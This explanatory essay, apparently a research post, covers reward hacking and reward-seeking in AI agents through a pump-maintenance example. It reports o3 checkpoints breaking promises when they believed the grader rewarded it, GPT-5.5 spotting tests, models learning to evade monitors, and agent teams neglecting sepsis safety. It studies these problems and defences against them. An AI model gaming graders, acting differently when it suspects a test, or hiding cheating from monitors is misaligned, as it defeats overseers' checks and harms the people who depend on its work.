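Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. Reward hacking means getting a high reward through behaviour the designers didn't intend. Reward-seeking means working out what will earn a high reward and acting on that. A reward-seeker can still behave well. In Meinke's example, a model decides not to cheat on a programming task because a grader would probably notice. An agent that maintains pumps only because it fears an inspection is also a reward-seeker.

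Asking the agent about its motives wouldn't settle what they are. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead changed what models believed. They wrote two sets of documents that made opposite claims about what a model's grader rewards, and trained a separate copy of the model on each set. They kept these claims out of the instructions because a capable model might recognise them there as a test. Both copies then did the same task, and any difference in their behaviour showed how much it depended on their beliefs about the grader.

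In one task, the model could keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the job. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
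| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended mostly on what it thought the grader wanted. This effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is a different model with a different training run, so this result doesn't refute the finding about o3, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seekers.

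The same method would suit the pumps. One copy of the agent would learn that graders inspect equipment after the agent leaves, and the other that they look only at running costs. If the first copy did all the upkeep and the second did none, an owner could infer very little from a good handover test result about how the agent would maintain a building that nobody inspects.

Even this method can fail if the agent suspects a test. Højmark and colleagues show a case in which GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and users as a test, and submitted the code that users preferred. They chose the example by hand, so we don't know how often this happens. Evaluators can make the test harder to recognize by replacing the ten identical pumps and round prices with records from a real plant. They could also inspect some equipment in buildings where the agent already works, without telling the agent,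 and compare the equipment's condition with the test results.

### Four rules for the same ten pumps

Developers can use the same plant to compare ways of training an agent to do upkeep. The table is for pumps that wear slowly and an agent that finds the highest-scoring plan for which pumps to maintain each month.

| Rule | Agent's best plan | Agent's score | Pump life lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running costs only | Skip all upkeep | 0 | $3,000 |
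| Handover charge of $25 per lost month | Do all upkeep | −600 | $0 |
| Random end date, 12 months away on average | Skip the first 23 months, then maintain | About −80 on average | About $2,600 on average |
| At least 18 months of life left in every pump | Skip 6 months of upkeep | −300 | $1,500 |
| 5% chance of an audit each month, $150 fine per skipped job | Do all upkeep | −600 | $0 |

The handover charge works because each skipped month saves $5 but costs $25. In a simulator, the developer can read the true condition of every part directly, so the agent could learn to maintain parts that have no sensors in the real building. It is less certain that the agent would keep maintaining those parts in the real building without the charge, especially if it is a reward-seeker.

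A random end date does little to prevent neglect. Suppose each month has a 1 in 12 chance of being the last. If the agent had to choose once between constant upkeep and none, constant upkeep would cost it $600 on average for the ten pumps, and no upkeep about $850 in repeated replacements. But an agent that can choose each month does better by letting the pumps wear almost to the point of failure and only then starting upkeep. In most runs, the period ends before it has to pay for anything. Making the period longer doesn't help, because the agent can still run the pumps down first.

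A random end date works better for damage that upkeep can't halt once it has begun, such as a spreading crack. An agent that doesn't know the date can't put off upkeep until the last moment, and it has a harder time neglecting equipment in the final months before handover.

A minimum-condition constraint forbids the agent from letting any pump's condition fall below a set level. Developers can enforce it by raising a penalty during training until the agent stops violating the limit. As with the penalty in Holtman's car factory, the agent still has a strong incentive to use up all the life above the limit. The constraint suits equipment with a clear danger level better than equipment whose slow decline is itself expensive.

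Random audits need the least measurement. If an auditor has a 5 percent chance of checking a pump in any month, a fine of P costs the agent 0.05 × P on average for each skipped job. Skipping a job saves $5, so the fine has to exceed $100 to make skipping unprofitable.

Rare audits make learning slow. With a 5 percent chance of an audit each month, 54 percent of 12-month training runs would have none, and in those runs skipping upkeep would look like the better plan. A developer with a simulator can avoid this by deducting the expected fine every time the agent skips a job. For a $150 fine, that is $7.50 a month. The incentive is the same, but the agent receives the penalty immediately. The owner would still need to audit the real plant.

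Paying the agent for each maintenance job would reward unnecessary work, though it may seem simpler than any of these rules. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with the means they expect will achieve it. Upkeep is a means of keeping pumps working cheaply. If the owner paid the agent $8 for every $5 job, the agent would gain $3 each time, so it would maintain the worthless fans and perhaps order the same job twice.

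### Why one kind of bonus for good condition changes nothing

A developer might also try to give the agent points each month for keeping the pumps in good condition. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied a common form of this idea, called potential-based reward shaping. The developer chooses a function Φ that gives every state a value, and adds this to the agent's reward at each step:

γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(present state)

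Let the discount factor γ be 1, and let Φ for one pump be $25 times its remaining months of life, so that Φ is $600 for a new pump. An agent that skips a month of upkeep then loses $25 immediately, which looks like a strong reason to do the work.

The bonus nevertheless leaves the best plan unchanged. When the steps are added up, each value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and everything cancels except the first and last terms:

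total bonus = Φ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

The standard method sets the final value to zero. Every plan then receives the same total, minus the starting value of $600, so the bonus can't make one plan better than another. Without discounting, one pump over 12 months looks like this:

| | Maintained pump | Neglected pump |
|---|---|---|
| Upkeep paid | −$60 | $0 |
| Bonus during the year | $0 | −$300 |
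| Last step, if the final value is set to zero | −$600 | −$300 |
| Total, if the final value is set to zero | −$660 | −$600 |
| Total, if the final value is kept | −$60 | −$300 |

If the final value is set to zero, the agent gets its $300 back on the last step, and neglect is again better by $60. If the developer keeps the final value, neglecting the pump makes the year's bonus $300 lower than maintaining it would, which is the same amount as the handover charge.

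Setting the final value to zero makes sense if the aim is only to speed up learning. It guarantees that the bonus won't distort the agent's goal, and the agent gets feedback on a skipped job immediately instead of two years later. Such a bonus could therefore reduce neglect by error. Reducing neglect by incentive requires keeping the final value, because that is the only part of the bonus that depends on the condition in which the agent leaves the pumps.

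### When audits teach an agent to hide neglect

An agent trained with audits may learn to do only the maintenance that auditors can see. If every audit measured only the vibration of a pump's bearing, an agent could learn to grease the bearing and ignore the seal. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with automated monitors in training, where penalising the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect.

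Their alternative uses no penalty. When the monitor detects cheating, the training procedure confines what the model learns from that attempt to a separate set of parameters, which the developers delete afterwards. In their experiments, this prevented cheating, including kinds that the monitor missed, while the model still learned the task. They tried it only with small models and simple monitors. A developer could adapt the method to the plant by treating every training run that ends with worn pumps as detected cheating.

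An owner can also keep one inspection method out of training. For example, auditors could measure vibration during training, and the evaluator could later open a few pumps. Any gap between the two results would reveal upkeep done only to pass the audits.

### Habits that spread because they go with high scores

Training can weaken an agent's tendency to maintain assets even if nobody penalises maintenance. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a small simulation in which a trait became more common when it tended to occur with high reward and less common when it tended to occur with low reward.

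Suppose half of an agent's early attempts at running a plant include upkeep. Upkeep takes time away from production, so these attempts succeed 40 percent of the time, while attempts without it succeed 60 percent of the time. If training weighted each kind of attempt by its success rate, upkeep would appear in 40 percent of attempts in the next round and 31 percent in the round after. A language model that started out doing upkeep could lose the habit this way.

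Developers might respond by training the agent on many kinds of equipment, so that it learns to look after roofs and lifts as well as pumps. But this variety may also encourage the agent to work out what the grader checks, because that can help with every kind of equipment, while knowing how to grease a bearing helps only with machines that have bearings. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

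If that prediction holds for maintenance agents, training on every kind of equipment could produce an agent that maintains only what it expects someone to inspect. Owners could still use such an agent safely for parts they audit, since a reward-seeker has good reason to maintain those. For parts that nobody can inspect, like the inside of a sealed cable fitting, they would need another safeguard, such as replacing the whole fitting on a fixed schedule.

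### Teams with nobody in charge of the whole plant

A large plant might have several agents, each responsible for part of it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that such teams can neglect problems that a single agent would have dealt with. In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but the researchers had designed the task so that no program could do both.

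Either a single agent built the whole program, or a manager agent divided the work among eight others. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate of the teams' programs was about 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and only about 1 point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on another task, so an owner can't predict a team's behaviour from how capable its model is.

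Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished program was safe. When they saw a problem outside their own part, they were more likely to ignore it or leave it to someone else. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. In the sepsis task, the only reliable remedy was to have the manager write safety requirements for the whole system and to make one agent responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any part of the program.

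The pump test could include a team version, with a corroding pipe between two agents' areas. The evaluator would compare the team's neglect with that of a single agent running the same plant, then repeat the team version with one agent in charge of the condition of all the equipment. That agent would need a written standard for the pipe and permission to order repairs in either area.

Srinivasan and colleagues aimed only to make teams behave as well as a single agent. If a single agent would skip the pipe's maintenance because its score counts only running costs, a team with one member in charge will probably skip it too unless the owner also changes the score.
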